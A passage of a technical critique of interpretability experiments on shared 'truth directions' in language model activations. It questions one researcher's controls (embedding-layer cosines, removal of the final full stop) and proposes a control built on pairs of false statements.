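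Vicidomini's control at the embeddings, before the first layer, can't rule this out. Every statement ends in a full stop, and the activations come from that token, so at the embeddings the two activations in a pair are identical and their difference is zero. The decomposition then has no direction to find and presumably returns the same default vector for every relation. That would explain why all 528 cosines were exactly 1, which Vicidomini interprets as the absence of any category structure.

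After a few layers, the average agreement between models was only 0.027. This measurement is more informative, but information about the answer may not have reached the full stop by then. Another of Vicidomini's checks, which removed the full stop, fits the word-meaning explanation well. The last token is then part of the answer, so the differences between activations partly reflect which words the answer contains. Removing the full stop rotated the overall truth axis by more than 60 degrees, but the arrangement still had a correlation of 0.775 with the original.

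A better control would use pairs of false statements with different wrong answers, such as statements that name two different languages a person doesn't speak. If the axes for these pairs had the same arrangement across models, with correlations near 0.8, the agreement would reflect the answers' meanings rather than their truth. If the correlations were much lower, the case for a shared arrangement of truth directions would be stronger.
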